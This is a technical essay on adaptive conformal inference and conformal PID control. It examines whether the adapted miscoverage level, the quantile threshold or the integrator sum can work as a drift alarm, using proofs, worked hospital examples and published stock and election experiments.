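# The adapted miscoverage level in adaptive conformal inference as a drift alarm

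## What does adaptive conformal inference adjust as it runs?

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), a method for putting reliable error margins around a machine-learning model's predictions while the data change. For each new case, ACI issues a prediction set, which is a range of values or a list of labels that should contain the true outcome at a chosen rate, for example 90% of the time. Once the outcome is known, ACI adjusts one number, the miscoverage level, to make the next set slightly larger or smaller.

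Anyone running such a model also wants to know when the incoming data have drifted from its training data. The adapted miscoverage level changes in response to errors, and drift causes errors, so a plot of the level over time could plausibly work as a drift alarm. Whether it does depends largely on how much the level varies when the data haven't drifted.

### Prediction sets from past scores

ACI builds on conformal prediction, a framework that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts how many days a patient will stay (the example and its numbers are invented).

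1. Fit the model on one part of the past data.
2. On the other part, the calibration set, compute a score for every case. The score measures how badly the outcome fits the prediction, and larger is worse. Here it is the gap in days between the predicted and the actual stay.
3. Sort the scores and pick a cut-off. With n calibration cases and a target level α, the share of outcomes that the sets may miss, the cut-off is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 99 cases and α = 0.1 that is the 90th smallest score.
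4. For a new patient, put into the set every length of stay whose score would be at or below the cut-off. If the 90th smallest score is 2.5 days and the model predicts 6 days, the set runs from 3.5 to 8.5 days.

The set contains the true outcome with a guaranteed probability of at least 1 − α. Principato and Stoltz (2026) note in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* that this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal, so the sets are not overly conservative.

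If the new patient is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. The set misses the outcome only when that score is among the ten largest, which happens 10% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, because its large scores lead to a large cut-off and large sets, which still cover 90% of outcomes.

The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. If later cases in a stream come from a different distribution, exchangeability fails, and the new score may not behave like another draw from the calibration scores. Coverage can then fall from 90% to 80% or 50%, and nothing in the procedure corrects it.

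### The update

ACI gives up on exchangeability and uses feedback instead. The order of events matters: an input arrives, the method issues a set, the outcome comes in, and only then does anything change. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) separates two things that could change at that point, the underlying model and the threshold that turns scores into sets, and observes that most work in this field takes the model as given. ACI acts on the threshold side only. It replaces the fixed α in step 3 with an adapted level α_t and moves that level by the rule

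α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the outcome at step t fell outside the set (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit). Gibbs and Candès set the step size γ to 0.005 in their experiments because it gave fairly stable paths that could still follow the shifts in their data.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss changes the level by 0.005 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.0045, and a hit changes it by 0.005 × 0.1 = +0.0005. A lower level means a higher cut-off and so a larger set. For the hospital with 99 calibration cases, a run of bad luck would go like this:

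| Step | Level α_t | Cut-off (position among the 99 scores) | Outcome | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 90th | miss | 0.0955 |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 91st | hit | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 91st | hit | 0.0965 |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 91st | miss | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 91st | miss | 0.0875 |
| 6 | 0.0875 | 92nd | hit | 0.0880 |

Nine hits raise the level by exactly as much as one miss lowers it, so the level holds steady on average only when one case in ten is a miss. If the current distribution produces more misses than that, the level falls until the prediction sets are large enough to bring the miss rate back to one in ten. The level would settle at the ideal level, α*, which gives a true miss rate of exactly α under the current distribution.

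The table also shows the level changing at steps where the cut-off stays the same. Principato and Stoltz point out that a fixed calibration set allows only a finite number of different prediction sets, and that the prediction set changes only when the level crosses a multiple of 1/(n + 1). The level therefore records what has happened in more detail than the prediction sets do.

A close relative of ACI adjusts the score cut-off directly instead of the miscoverage level, raising it after a miss and lowering it after a hit. Conformal PID control, a later method, extends that version with ideas from control engineering.

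### Why the miss rate returns to its target

Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate equals α for any sequence of data. The proof has two steps and uses essentially no probability.

The first step shows that the level α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. When the level is below 0, ACI includes every possible outcome, so a miss is impossible and the level next moves up. When it is above 1, ACI includes nothing, so every outcome is a miss and the level next moves down. Each move is smaller than γ, so the level can go below 0 or above 1 by at most γ.

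The second step adds up all the moves from the start to step T:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ[(α − err_1) + (α − err_2) + … + (α − err_T)].

Dividing by γT and rearranging gives

(average of err_1, …, err_T) − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the target. On the right, the first step limits how far apart α_1 and α_{T+1} can be, which is at most max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ. Hence

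|miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT),

and this shrinks to zero as T grows.

With α_1 = 0.1 and T = 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.905/5, or about 0.18, when γ = 0.005. When γ = 0.05, it is 0.95/50, or about 0.02. The first bound looks nearly useless, since it would permit a miss rate of 28% for a 10% target.

Gibbs and Candès state the bound in symmetric form, which makes it looser than it needs to be. Bounding the two directions separately takes only a small extra calculation and gives a much tighter limit on excess misses. The miss rate is too high only if the level has fallen, and from 0.1 the level can fall only to −γ. With γ = 0.005, the excess over the first 1,000 steps is then at most 0.105/5 = 0.021, so the miss rate cannot exceed 12.1% on any data. With γ = 0.05, it cannot exceed 10.3%. The larger figure of 0.18 comes entirely from the harmless direction, in which the sets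 miss too rarely.

The coverage bound needs few assumptions, so it holds widely, but for the same reason coverage is poor evidence that a model is healthy. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström (2024), in *Beyond Conformal Predictors*, went through the same proof and found that it needs no property of conformal prediction. The proof requires only that the method output a set containing every possible outcome at levels of 0 or less and the empty set at levels of 1 or more. The bound would still hold if the sets in between were random, or if the model had stopped working.

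### Three kinds of change

"Drift" covers several different events, and a hospital would respond to them differently.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a heart-monitoring model that moves from a general hospital to a specialist cardiac centre, where referred patients may arrive with higher baseline values of a cardiac blood marker. Coverage can then worsen even though the model performs as well as before for each type of patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sets miss 5% of routine cases and 25% of complicated ones. If three patients in four are routine, the overall miss rate is 10%. If the proportions swap, it rises to 20%.

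In label shift, the frequency of the outcomes changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. This occurs, for example, when a hospital uses a deterioration model on a new ward where more patients deteriorate but deteriorating patients present in the same way.

The third kind is a degrading model. One form is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, often called concept drift. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports a case from a US hospital where COVID-19 altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% while true cases fell, and the hospital had to retire the algorithm. The other form is a fault in the scoring model, as when a laboratory switches the unit of a blood test and nobody adjusts the model's input.

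Real episodes are not always easy to classify as either concept drift or covariate shift. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the pandemic's effect on models of hospital occupancy as an example of concept drift, because admissions shifted sharply towards higher-risk patients. But a change in the mix of patients seems to fit covariate shift at least as well.

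### How to judge an alarm

A drift alarm is a rule that fires when some statistic of the stream crosses a limit. A false alarm is one that fires when nothing has changed. If there was a change, the detection delay is the number of steps between the change and the alarm. The run length is the number of steps before the alarm fires for any reason. A good alarm has a long run length when nothing changes and a short one after a change.

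Reducing false alarms makes detection slower. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) uses a CUSUM-type alarm, which accumulates evidence from whichever starting point makes it strongest, and notes that a higher limit lengthens the delay. Comparing two alarms therefore means little unless both have the same rate of false alarms.

There are two common ways to limit false alarms, and *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) covers both. One caps the probability that the alarm ever fires without a change, while the other requires only a long enough average run length without a change. On a ward that scores 200 patients a day, an average run length of 10,000 steps means about one false alarm every 50 days, which staff could probably tolerate. The paper also notes that if the distribution before the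 change is unknown, watching for longer after the change gives no more information about that distribution, so a detector needs enough data from before the change to establish what was normal.

### Where the sign of drift goes

ACI removes the obvious signal of drift, a rise in the miss rate. Without ACI, sets that should miss 10% of outcomes might start to miss 20%, and somebody would investigate.

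Gibbs and Candès used ACI to predict the daily volatility of stocks and tracked coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They plot four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage on all four stayed within the variation expected if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss. They rightly present this as a success, but it also means that coverage over those windows gave little sign of the crisis.

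*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which a language model answers ten-option questions. When the stream of questions shifted heavily towards philosophy, a fixed threshold missed 48.6% of the right answers. Online conformal prediction, run on the same scores, missed 10.7%, compared with 10.1% without the shift, and its average set grew only from 8.84 options to 8.89. The fixed threshold admitted just 5.65 options on the philosophy questions, so the adapting threshold must have moved a long way to keep the sets at 8.89. The shift was therefore visible in the correction to the threshold, but barely in online conformal prediction's miss rate or set size.

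The unrolled recursion shows this exactly. Overall, the level falls by γ times the excess of misses over the target, or rises by γ times the shortfall. If the level has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 with γ = 0.005, there have been exactly ten more misses than the target allows. The level is 0.05 whether those ten extra misses came over 1,000 steps, for a miss rate of 11%, or over 10,000 steps, for a rate of 10.1%, which is too close to the target to attract attention. Atarmla (2026) writes in *The Price of Self-Calibration* that the coverage guarantee certifies "that the bookkeeping closes, not that anything was watched".

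Each update requires err_t, which can be computed only once the true outcome is known. Gibbs and Candès restrict their method to settings where the outcome appears at every step. A stock's price is known by the next day, but a patient's length of stay is not. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) is one attempt to handle outcomes that arrive late.

No published study seems to have set an alarm threshold on α_t and measured its false alarms and delays. Atarmla comes closest. It runs detectors on the miss rate within a sliding window, using the version of the method that moves the score cut-off directly. It also proves that the excess of misses in a window equals the net movement of the cut-off divided by the step size, so testing one is equivalent to testing the other. The same addition as in the proof above gives this identity for α_t, with the sign reversed. The measured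 detection rates may not hold for α_t, because they come from simulated Gaussian scores and from the cut-off rather than the level.

Other recent work bases the alarm on something other than the adapted miscoverage level. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, runs a separate monitor alongside the conformal adaptation that compares recent scores with a reference sample. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) checks coverage at a given threshold and resets the threshold once the error grows too large. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use test martingales, which track the wealth from betting against a hypothesis. This wealth cannot grow on average while the hypothesis holds, so large wealth is evidence against it.

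## What does the path of the adapted level show after a shift?

The path of the adapted level shows how many more misses have occurred than the target allows. Over any stretch, this excess equals the fall in the level divided by γ, as the sum in the coverage proof implies. With γ = 0.005, a fall of 0.02 means four excess misses. If the target is 10%, an average drop of 0.00025 per step means a miss rate of 15%.

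The adapted level reflects how many outcomes fell outside their prediction sets, but not how far outside they fell. A patient who stays one hour past the upper limit lowers the level by as much as one who stays a month past it. One miss lowers the level by as much as nine hits raise it, so the level can drop from 0.10 to below zero in 23 steps but needs at least 200 to climb back.

### The ideal level and the approach to it

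Let M(a) be the true miss rate, under the current distribution, of sets built at level a. Gibbs and Candès define the ideal level α* as the highest level a between 0 and 1 at which M(a) is at most α. If M is continuous, M(α*) = α. When nothing has changed since calibration and the calibration set is large, M(a) is close to a, so α* is close to α. When scores have grown, a cut-off that used to miss 10% of outcomes misses more, and α* lies below α.

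On average, one update changes the level by γ(α − M(α_t)). Near α*, the miss rate is roughly a straight line with some slope c, so that M(α_t) − α = c(α_t − α*). Substituting this in gives

average of (α_{t+1} − α*) = (1 − cγ)(α_t − α*).

The gap to the ideal level is therefore multiplied by (1 − cγ) at every step. Gibbs and Candès derive this for a miss-rate curve made of two straight pieces, one from 0 at level 0 to α at level α*, and the other from there to 1 at level 1. They track the average and ignore the noise from individual hits and misses.

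Suppose a sudden shift moves α* from 0.10 to 0.05. On their curve the slope above α* is 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95. The rest is arithmetic from the formula, with γ = 0.005:

| Steps after the shift | Average level | True miss rate | Extra misses so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 14.7% | 0 |
| 50 | 0.089 | 13.7% | 2.1 |
| 146 | 0.075 | 12.4% | 5.0 |
| 300 | 0.062 | 11.1% | 7.6 |
| 485 | 0.055 | 10.5% | 9.0 |
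| 1,000 | 0.050 | 10.0% | 9.9 |

After a shift, the level covers half the distance to its new value in 146 steps and nine tenths of it in 485. By the halfway point, a monitor would have counted about 20 misses instead of the expected 15. This is weak evidence of a shift, because the level also fluctuates randomly when nothing has changed.

A steeper curve speeds up the approach but doesn't change the total of ten extra misses. If prediction errors are normally distributed around zero, for example, their standard deviation has to grow by only 19% to move α* to 0.05. The miss rate then starts at 16.7%, and the level gets halfway to α* in about 100 steps.

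### Slow and temporary shifts

If α* slides by a small amount v per step, the adapted level lags behind it. The drift widens the gap by v at each step and the updates close a fraction cγ of it, so the gap settles at v/(cγ). If α* slides from 0.10 to 0.05 over 5,000 steps, with c = 1 and γ = 0.005, the gap is 0.002 and the level runs about 200 steps behind α*. The true miss rate during the slide is about 10.2%, which is too close to the 10% target to notice in a coverage record, but the path shows nearly the full decline as a gentle slope. The path probably adds most to the miss rate when drift is slow.

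A temporary shift makes the adapted level dip. If α* drops to 0.05 for 100 steps and then recovers, the level falls to about 0.081 on average. If the drop lasts only 20 steps, the level falls by 0.0045 on average, which is as much as a single chance miss would lower it.

After a short episode, the level takes longer to recover than the episode lasted. Once conditions return to normal, the level is still below the ideal, so the sets are too large and misses are too rare until this shortage offsets the excess misses from the episode. With c = 1, the remaining gap halves every 138 steps. A reader who checks the plot 100 steps after the episode ends still sees more than half of the dip and could easily mistake it for a shift in progress.

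A dip can also appear without any shift in distribution. In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) simulated prediction errors in which each error was 0.99 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The process stayed the same throughout, but large errors came in long runs. With the level fixed at 0.10, the intervals covered 72.6% of outcomes and missed many in a row. ACI responded to those runs and covered 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. On such data the level dips during stretches of bad forecasts, and a reader can't distinguish these from short shifts using the plot alone.

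### Saturation: when the level runs out of room

Suppose a fault makes the hospital's model useless, so that every finite set misses. The level falls by 0.0045 per step, from 0.1 to 0.001 after 22 misses and to −0.0035 after 23. Below zero the sets are unbounded and can't miss, so the level rises by 0.0005 per step until it is no longer negative. The next set is finite and misses, and the level drops below zero again.

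From then on, nine in every ten prediction sets are unbounded, and the tenth, the only informative one, misses the outcome. Coverage over any later stretch of a few hundred steps is still 90%, exactly on target. Over the first 1,000 steps, which include the initial collapse, the miss rate is only 12.0%.

With a small calibration set, saturation starts while the adapted level is still a little above zero. For the hospital with 99 past cases, any level below 0.01 requires the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which does not exist, so the sets are already unbounded after 21 misses.

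Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) produced this behaviour on purpose in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. They ran ACI on a sequence of 5,283 scores that rose in equal steps from 0 to 0.5, with the largest allowed cut-off set at 1. Every new score was larger than all earlier ones, so no cut-off taken from past scores could cover it. ACI used the maximum cut-off on most rounds and occasionally used a lower one, which failed to cover the new score. Its intervals had an average width of 1.839, where the widest possible interval was 2. This is close to the 1.85 expected from the nine-in-ten pattern (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5, where 0.5 is the average width of an interval that just reaches the current score). The competing method, MVP, had an average width of 0.526.

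It doesn't take a useless model to use up most of the scale. A deterioration has only the range from 0.10 down to 0 in which to show itself. For normal errors around zero and a fixed, large calibration set, the ideal level works out as follows:

| Typical error, relative to calibration | Ideal level |
|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 0.100 |
| 1.19 times | 0.050 |
| 1.5 times | 0.014 |
| 2 times | 0.001 |
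| 3 times | below 0.00001 |

The adapted level differs by 0.001 between a doubling and a tripling of the errors. That is less than a quarter of the drop from one miss, so the path doesn't show which one occurred. Scores with heavier tails would spread the values out more but wouldn't remove the floor.

The path also depends on the kind of shift. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* simulates changes in the average error and in the spread of the errors, and notes that only an extreme change in the average forces a miss at every step. When the spread grows, the errors still centre on zero, so some outcomes land inside the finite sets and saturation is less regular.

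Infinite intervals are rare on milder data. Hallberg Szabadváry and Löfström ran ACI with γ ≈ 0.014 on 6,397 red and white wines, two groups known not to be exchangeable with each other. Conformal intervals were infinite in 0.08% of cases and ordinary least-squares intervals in 0.22%. Zaffran and colleagues warn that infinite intervals become frequent when the step size is large.

Saturation does not keep an alarm from firing initially, because a level that reaches zero within 23 steps crosses any sensible limit on the way. After that, the level stays at zero and no longer shows whether the model is getting worse. Unbounded sets are easy to count, so a monitor can at least record when this happens.

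### Forgetting: when the calibration set catches up

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed calibration set. Principato and Stoltz remark that in practice users prefer to update the training and calibration sets over time. In that case, the level can return to α even though the model is still as bad as it was on the day of the shift.

Say the set always holds the last w scores. Just after a shift, all of them come from the old distribution. After k steps, a share k/w comes from the new one. The cut-off that would now miss exactly 10% of outcomes has a share α*_0 of the old scores above it, where α*_0 is the ideal level right after the shift, and 10% of the new scores. The ideal level at that moment is the share of all calibration scores above that cut-off:

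α* = (1 − k/w) α*_0 + (k/w) α.

This is a large-sample argument that follows from the definitions; none of the works discussed here states it in this form. It means that α* climbs back in a straight line and reaches α once the window has turned over completely. The level has to chase a target that is already on its way home. For the same shift as before, with α*_0 = 0.05, γ = 0.005 and c taken as 1, the average path bottoms out here:

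| Calibration set | Lowest average level | Reached after | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.050 (in the limit) | – | 10 |
| Last 1,250 scores | 0.066 | about 400 steps | 6.8 |
| Last 250 scores | 0.082 | about 160 steps | 3.5 |
| Last 100 scores | 0.091 | about 80 steps | 1.9 |

With a calibration window of 100, a permanent shift leaves a dip of about two misses in the adapted level, which then drifts back to 0.10. This looks like the path after a brief disturbance, but if the errors are normally distributed, they are still 19% larger than before the shift, and the prediction sets are 19% wider. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* uses windows of 250 and 100 with shifts that last 800 steps, so in its simulations the calibration set is completely replaced well before each shift ends.

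Refitting the model can also return the adapted level to α. If the refitted model has learned the new pattern, its errors shrink and the level returns because the predictions have improved. If the outcomes have become harder to predict, refitting can't help much, but the level still returns as fresh scores enter the calibration set. A level near α therefore shows that recent scores resemble those in the calibration set, but the model may still be less accurate than it was before the shift.

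Forgetting old data is desirable if the only goals are coverage and small prediction sets. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, argue that keeping the model and score distribution fixed is a disadvantage under drift, because old scores stop reflecting the current situation, α* swings widely, and the adapted level has more difficulty tracking it. For drift monitoring, however, those swings are useful.

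In newer designs, the level has even less to correct. *OmniST* (2026), a forecasting system for sensor networks, recommends setting the basic width of the interval from a rolling window of recent errors and using ACI only to correct the remaining bias in coverage. The rolling window accounts for most of a lasting increase in error, so the level reflects only the remainder.

Saturation can still occur with a rolling window, though. Bastani and colleagues give ACI's lookback as 100 in their experiments, which presumably means it drew its cut-offs from the last 100 scores. ACI still failed on the rising sequence because even the newest past score was too small.

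### Published paths: stocks and election night

In their 2021 paper, Gibbs and Candès plot the realised path of α_t for both experiments. In both, they refitted the model and renewed the calibration set as new outcomes arrived, so the paths are subject to forgetting.

For stock volatility, a standard financial model was refitted every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years, and calibrated on the scores from the same period. In the plots for Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae, the adapted level stays roughly between 0.05 and 0.15 from the mid-2000s to 2020. With γ = 0.005, this means that the running count of misses was never more than about ten above or below the expected number, on series of several thousand days. None of the four paths comes near saturation, not even Fannie Mae's, which spans the 2008 crisis.

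The score in this experiment is the prediction error divided by the predicted volatility. According to the 2023 paper, if the financial model is right, this score has the same distribution in calm and turbulent markets, and α* never moves. Without the division, the scores grow with the volatility and α* varies a great deal. The level thus responds to turbulence that the model failed to anticipate, so its path does not show that the crisis was a small shift. An alarm for turbulence itself would have to use the undivided score, but Gibbs and Candès found that coverage then swings much further from 90%.

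In the election experiment, Gibbs and Candès replayed the 2020 US presidential count, predicting Joe Biden's vote total in each of about 3,000 counties. To imitate the order of reporting, they put the counties in the eastern time zone first and Hawaii last, with a random order inside each zone. They began predicting after the first 500 counties. For each prediction, they randomly split all earlier counties, using three quarters to fit the model and one quarter for calibration.

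The level here ranges roughly from 0.03 to 0.10, so it stays at or below its starting value for almost the whole night. A level of 0.03 corresponds to 14 extra misses. A path below the target is consistent with the fixed-level results, where coverage dropped sharply when the count moved into a new time zone. The calibration data also change more slowly in this design than with a rolling window, because old counties remain in the pool. After 1,000 eastern counties, the first 250 from the next zone make up only a fifth of the pool.

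Gibbs and Candès also tried an update that replaces the latest hit or miss with a weighted average of recent ones, where each weight is 0.95 times the next. This produced very similar but smoother paths. They present all these plots as illustrations of the method and don't compare the dips with a list of dated events, so the plots can't show how reliably a dip marks a shift.

### Does the level learn, or only react?

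A method can achieve correct coverage without a sensible level. Bastani and colleagues note that a method could "cheat" by issuing the set of all outcomes 90% of the time and the empty set otherwise. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a method as a baseline. It alternates infinite and empty sets on a fixed schedule, and its coverage error returns to exactly zero at the end of every cycle. ACI came close to this behavior on the rising scores.

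Bastani and colleagues therefore want the miss rate to be right not just overall but also for each value of the threshold, among the rounds in which the method used that value. MVP, unlike ACI, aims for this directly. On AMD's stock data, the two methods had similar overall coverage, but MVP's threshold settled on a few stable values and changed when the scores had drifted far enough, while ACI's fluctuated constantly.

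The criticism matters for an alarm because a low level can come from noise as well as from a change in the data. If α* stays at 0.10 and the level only fluctuates around it by chance, sets issued at a level of 0.05 will cover about 95% of outcomes, and sets issued at 0.15 about 85%. If the level is at 0.05 because α* has moved there, those sets will cover 90%. Coverage at each value of the level therefore shows which explanation is right.

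In the 2023 paper, Gibbs and Candès ran this check on the four stocks. They split the range of the level into bins and computed the coverage in each. Coverage was almost exactly 90% in a large majority of bins, and nearly all the error bars included 90%. They saw no sign of the tilt that a purely reactive method would produce, and the undivided score gave similar results. This is fairly good evidence that low levels in these series reflected real changes relative to the preceding five years.

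However, the check used DtACI, a successor to ACI that runs eight copies of it with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 and averages their levels, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently. A single copy with γ = 0.005 might do worse. The error bars come from resampling blocks of the data, and Gibbs and Candès say they are not guaranteed to be valid when the distribution shifts. Each bin also pools days from many years, so too many misses in one period can offset too few in another.

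Their simulations avoid the last problem because the true α* is known at every step. The outcomes are normal with a moving mean, and the sets always use the quantiles of the original distribution. DtACI followed α* closely through smooth drift and sudden jumps. MVP did so only when the mean stayed constant, and on the stock data it often behaved much like a fixed level. MVP's steadier threshold would look tidier on a monitoring screen, but it would apparently miss many of the shifts.

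The published curves are averages over 100 simulated runs with the same shifts, further smoothed over 50 steps, whereas a hospital has only one run. The ideal level α* also changes much less after a harmful shift than after a harmless one of the same size. In the most turbulent phase, the mean alternates between 1.5 standard deviations above and below its centre. For a 10% target and one-sided sets like those in the simulations, α* is about 0.003 when the mean is high and about 0.59 when it is low. A shift from the centre therefore lowers α* by about 0.10 in the harmful direction and raises it by about 0.49 in the harmless one.

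## How do the threshold and integrator in conformal PID control differ as signals?

A harmful shift pushes the adapted level towards zero, where it has little room left to signal further change. Adjusting the score cut-off directly, instead of the level, removes that floor. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, build a controller on this idea, following the scheme engineers use to hold a temperature or speed at a set value. A proportional part reacts to the latest error, an integral part to the running total of errors, and a derivative part to where the errors seem to be heading. In the conformal version, these parts are a quantile tracker, an integrator and a scorecaster, and the error at each step is err_t − α.

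### The quantile tracker

The tracker is the close relative of ACI that adjusts the score cut-off directly. It moves this threshold, q_t, after each outcome:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

Adding up all the moves, as in ACI's coverage proof, gives

q_{t+1} = q_1 + η[(err_1 − α) + … + (err_t − α)].

Each update uses only the latest outcome, but the threshold is a running total of all past outcomes, multiplied by a constant. In control terms, the tracker is a linear integrator.

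ACI does the same thing with each new score's rank among the past scores, expressed as a share between 0 and 1. The outcome falls outside ACI's set when this rank exceeds 1 − α_t, and ACI moves 1 − α_t exactly as the tracker moves q_t. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore treat ACI as a special case of the tracker. Because ranks can't exceed 1, ACI's coverage guarantee holds for any scores, whereas the tracker's guarantee requires the scores to stay below some finite bound, though the bound need not be known. Working with ranks is also what leads ACI to return infinite sets. When the two methods forecast Amazon's share price with large step sizes, both kept coverage very close to 90%, but ACI did so by frequently returning infinite sets and the tracker did not.

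### What the threshold shows

Suppose the hospital's cut-off is 2.5 days. If the typical error doubles, the threshold moves toward 5 days, and if it triples, toward 7.5. Those two cases would look the same on a plot of the adapted level. The threshold also has no calibration set, so a lasting rise in the errors keeps it high until somebody refits the model, whereas the signal fades in ACI with a rolling window.

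The drawback is that a sensible step size η depends on the units of the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to 0.1 times the largest score in a trailing window. If the hospital's errors are normally distributed and the window holds 100 cases, the largest score is typically about 4.2 days. The step size is then 0.42 days, and a single miss raises the threshold by 0.38 days, or 15% of its value.

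If one patient then stays 30 days longer than predicted, the step is 3 days until that case leaves the window. Each miss raises the threshold by 2.7 days, and the threshold's moves are about seven times as large as before, although one unusual patient is hardly a shift. A limit on the logarithm of the threshold would handle a proportional change in all the scores, but not a single outlier. Dividing each move of the threshold by the step size used for that move solves this. The sum of the results is the count of excess misses, but it loses the score units.

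Some newer methods update the threshold using more than whether each prediction was a hit or a miss. *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that depends on how far the score fell from the threshold. The term fades at extreme distances so that a single anomaly doesn't distort the threshold. *Relevance-Aware Thresholding in Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (Dupuy, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hit or miss with a graded value between 0 and 1. Both methods account for the severity of an error, which ACI ignores, but a rise in the threshold no longer converts into a number of misses.

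### The integrator on its own

The integrator keeps the running sum E_t = (err_1 − α) + … + (err_t − α) and turns it into a threshold through a saturation function r_t. This function must give a very large threshold once the sum is too high and a very small one once it is too low, where "too high" may grow with time, but more slowly than t. That condition is enough for Angelopoulos and colleagues to prove long-run coverage even for unbounded scores. Their default is the tangent integrator,

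r_t(x) = K_I tan(x log t / (t C_sat)),

with natural logarithms. K_I puts the output on the scale of the scores, and C_sat fixes how large the sum can get before the tangent shoots off to infinity.

This formula has an awkward consequence for a monitor, which takes one line of algebra and which none of the works discussed here seems to spell out. Suppose nothing changes and the right threshold is a constant q > 0. If the integrator alone must supply it, then K_I tan(E_t log t / (t C_sat)) = q, and so

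E_t = C_sat arctan(q/K_I) × t / log t.

The sum must keep growing as long as the stream runs. Suppose q = 2.5 days, K_I = 5 days and C_sat = 0.544, the reference value that Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) compute for 1,000 steps in *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*. The sum is then about 37 after 1,000 steps and 274 after 10,000. An alarm set at 50 excess misses would fire around step 1,440 even with no shift.

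The quantity to watch instead is

U_t = E_t log t / t,

which is the excess miss rate so far, multiplied by log t. It stays at C_sat arctan(q/K_I), here 0.25, while the threshold is constant, and moves to 0.43 if the right threshold doubles. U_t and the threshold determine each other, so in this set-up the integrator adds nothing that the threshold doesn't already show. The threshold is probably the better plot, since the arctangent squeezes large values together.

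Dividing by t / log t has its own drawback, because the same shift moves U_t more slowly the later it comes. To double the threshold, the integrator needs about 25 more misses than it would have collected without the shift if the shift comes at step 1,000, and about 190 more if it comes at step 10,000. The excess misses do at least become plain in the coverage record. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw the effect of this long memory with Google's share price, where an integrator stabilised coverage for most of the series but let it swing more towards the end. They suggest summing over a trailing window instead, which would also help an alarm.

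The integrator can saturate too late to serve as a drift alarm. The formula for C_sat is meant to cap the excess miss rate at a chosen δ by a chosen time T, but it rounds δ log T up to a whole number. For δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, it rounds 0.07 up to 1, and the tangent then reaches infinity only at about 124 excess misses. The miss rate could therefore be 22% before the integrator saturates.

### With the tracker added back

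Most versions of the method combine the integrator with a tracker. Whether the sum still grows depends on how the two are combined, which differs between published formulas.

*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025), which puts intervals around fitted equations of motion, sets the new threshold to η(err_t − α) + r_t(E_t), without adding the old threshold. Through the η term, a miss affects only the next set, so the integrator still has to supply the whole level of the threshold, and the sum E_t grows like t / log t.

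Liu and colleagues keep the tracker as a separate running state and add the integrator's output to it, as do Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*. If the tracker starts at zero with a fixed step, the two parts must satisfy

ηE_t + K_I tan(E_t log t / (t C_sat)) = q.

As t grows, the tangent term shrinks toward zero for any fixed sum, and E_t settles at q/η, where the tracker alone holds the threshold at q.

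*Conformal Online Learning of Deep Koopman Linear Embeddings* (2025), a paper on forecasting dynamical systems, adds η(err_t − α) + r_t(E_t) to the previous threshold at every step. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this conformal PI control. With this update, the threshold can hold steady only if the integrator's output, r_t(E_t), averages zero, which requires the sum E_t to be near zero.

For the hospital, with a fixed step of 0.42 days and a constant threshold of 2.5 days, the running sums work out as follows:

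| Steps | Integrator holds the level | Separate tracker plus integrator | Integrator added to the previous threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5 | 2.9 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 5.2 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 274 | 5.8 | about 0 |

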